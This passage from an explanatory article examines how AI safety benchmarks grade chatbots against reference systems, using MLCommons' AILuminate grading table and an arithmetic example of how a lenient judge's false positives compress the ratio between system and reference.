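Chen's data allow a direct check of the assumption, with the simple classifier as the reference. Before any training on legal questions, the language model inside COGNIT-Guard had 6.1 times as many false positives as the classifier on the legal questions (85 against 14), but only 0.65 times as many on SafetyBench-ZH (347 against 534). An indirect comparison would therefore make this model appear about nine times worse than itself. The classifier is a poor reference because, as Chen notes, such classifiers do much worse outside their own domain.

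Using several reference systems would make failures like this easier to spot. If the ratios between the references differ greatly from one benchmark to the other, the ratio between A and B probably does too. But anyone who can run a reference on both benchmarks can often also run A on benchmark 2 and compare it with B directly. References are most useful when that is impossible, for example because a developer has withdrawn A or because one benchmark's cases are private.

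### How AILuminate uses reference systems

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, grades chatbots against a reference in its AILuminate benchmark. The official safety test uses 12,000 private prompts per language in twelve hazard categories. In June 2026, the MLCommons website listed the safety benchmark as version 1.0, along with a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5. The 1.0 label is inconsistent with TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, which reported the addition of French as version 1.1.

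A system's grade depends on its violation rate divided by the reference's, as *AILuminate* (2025), the paper describing version 1.0, explains.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

The reference combines the two best-scoring models that have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. Its score, both overall and for each hazard, is the worse of the two models' scores, so the references for hate speech and violent crime may be different models. MLCommons describes the same procedure on its French results page, so the French reference may also differ from the English one. Two systems rated "Good" in different languages would then have been compared with different models.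 The reference will also probably improve over time. If its violation rate fell from 4% to 2%, a system that stayed at 4% would drop from Good to Fair.

AILuminate's judge is designed to miss few violations, and as a result it wrongly marks many safe responses as violations. These false positives add to both the system's rate and the reference's, which pushes the ratio between them towards 1. *AILuminate* argues that the bias has much less effect on grades because the reference's score shares it, but that would be true if the judge multiplied every rate by the same factor. Suppose the judge catches 95% of violations and wrongly marks 3% of safe responses. A system that violates the rules in 4% of responses would have a reported rate of 6.7%, and a reference with a true rate of 1% would have a reported rate of 3.9%. The true ratio of 4 would be graded Poor, but the reported ratio of 1.7 would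 be graded Fair. With this judge, even a system with no violations could not be graded Excellent. *AILuminate* acknowledges that the error band around a result can span several grades.

The grades are still a reasonable way to compare systems tested on the same prompts against the same reference, but they don't carry over to other prompts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models were rated Good or Very Good under ordinary use, but safety performance fell for every model tested with jailbreak prompts. A system's ratio to the reference would stay the same if every model's violation rate rose by the same factor, but the ratio probably depends on the attack. In preliminary tests that *AILuminate* describes, jailbreaking techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on others.
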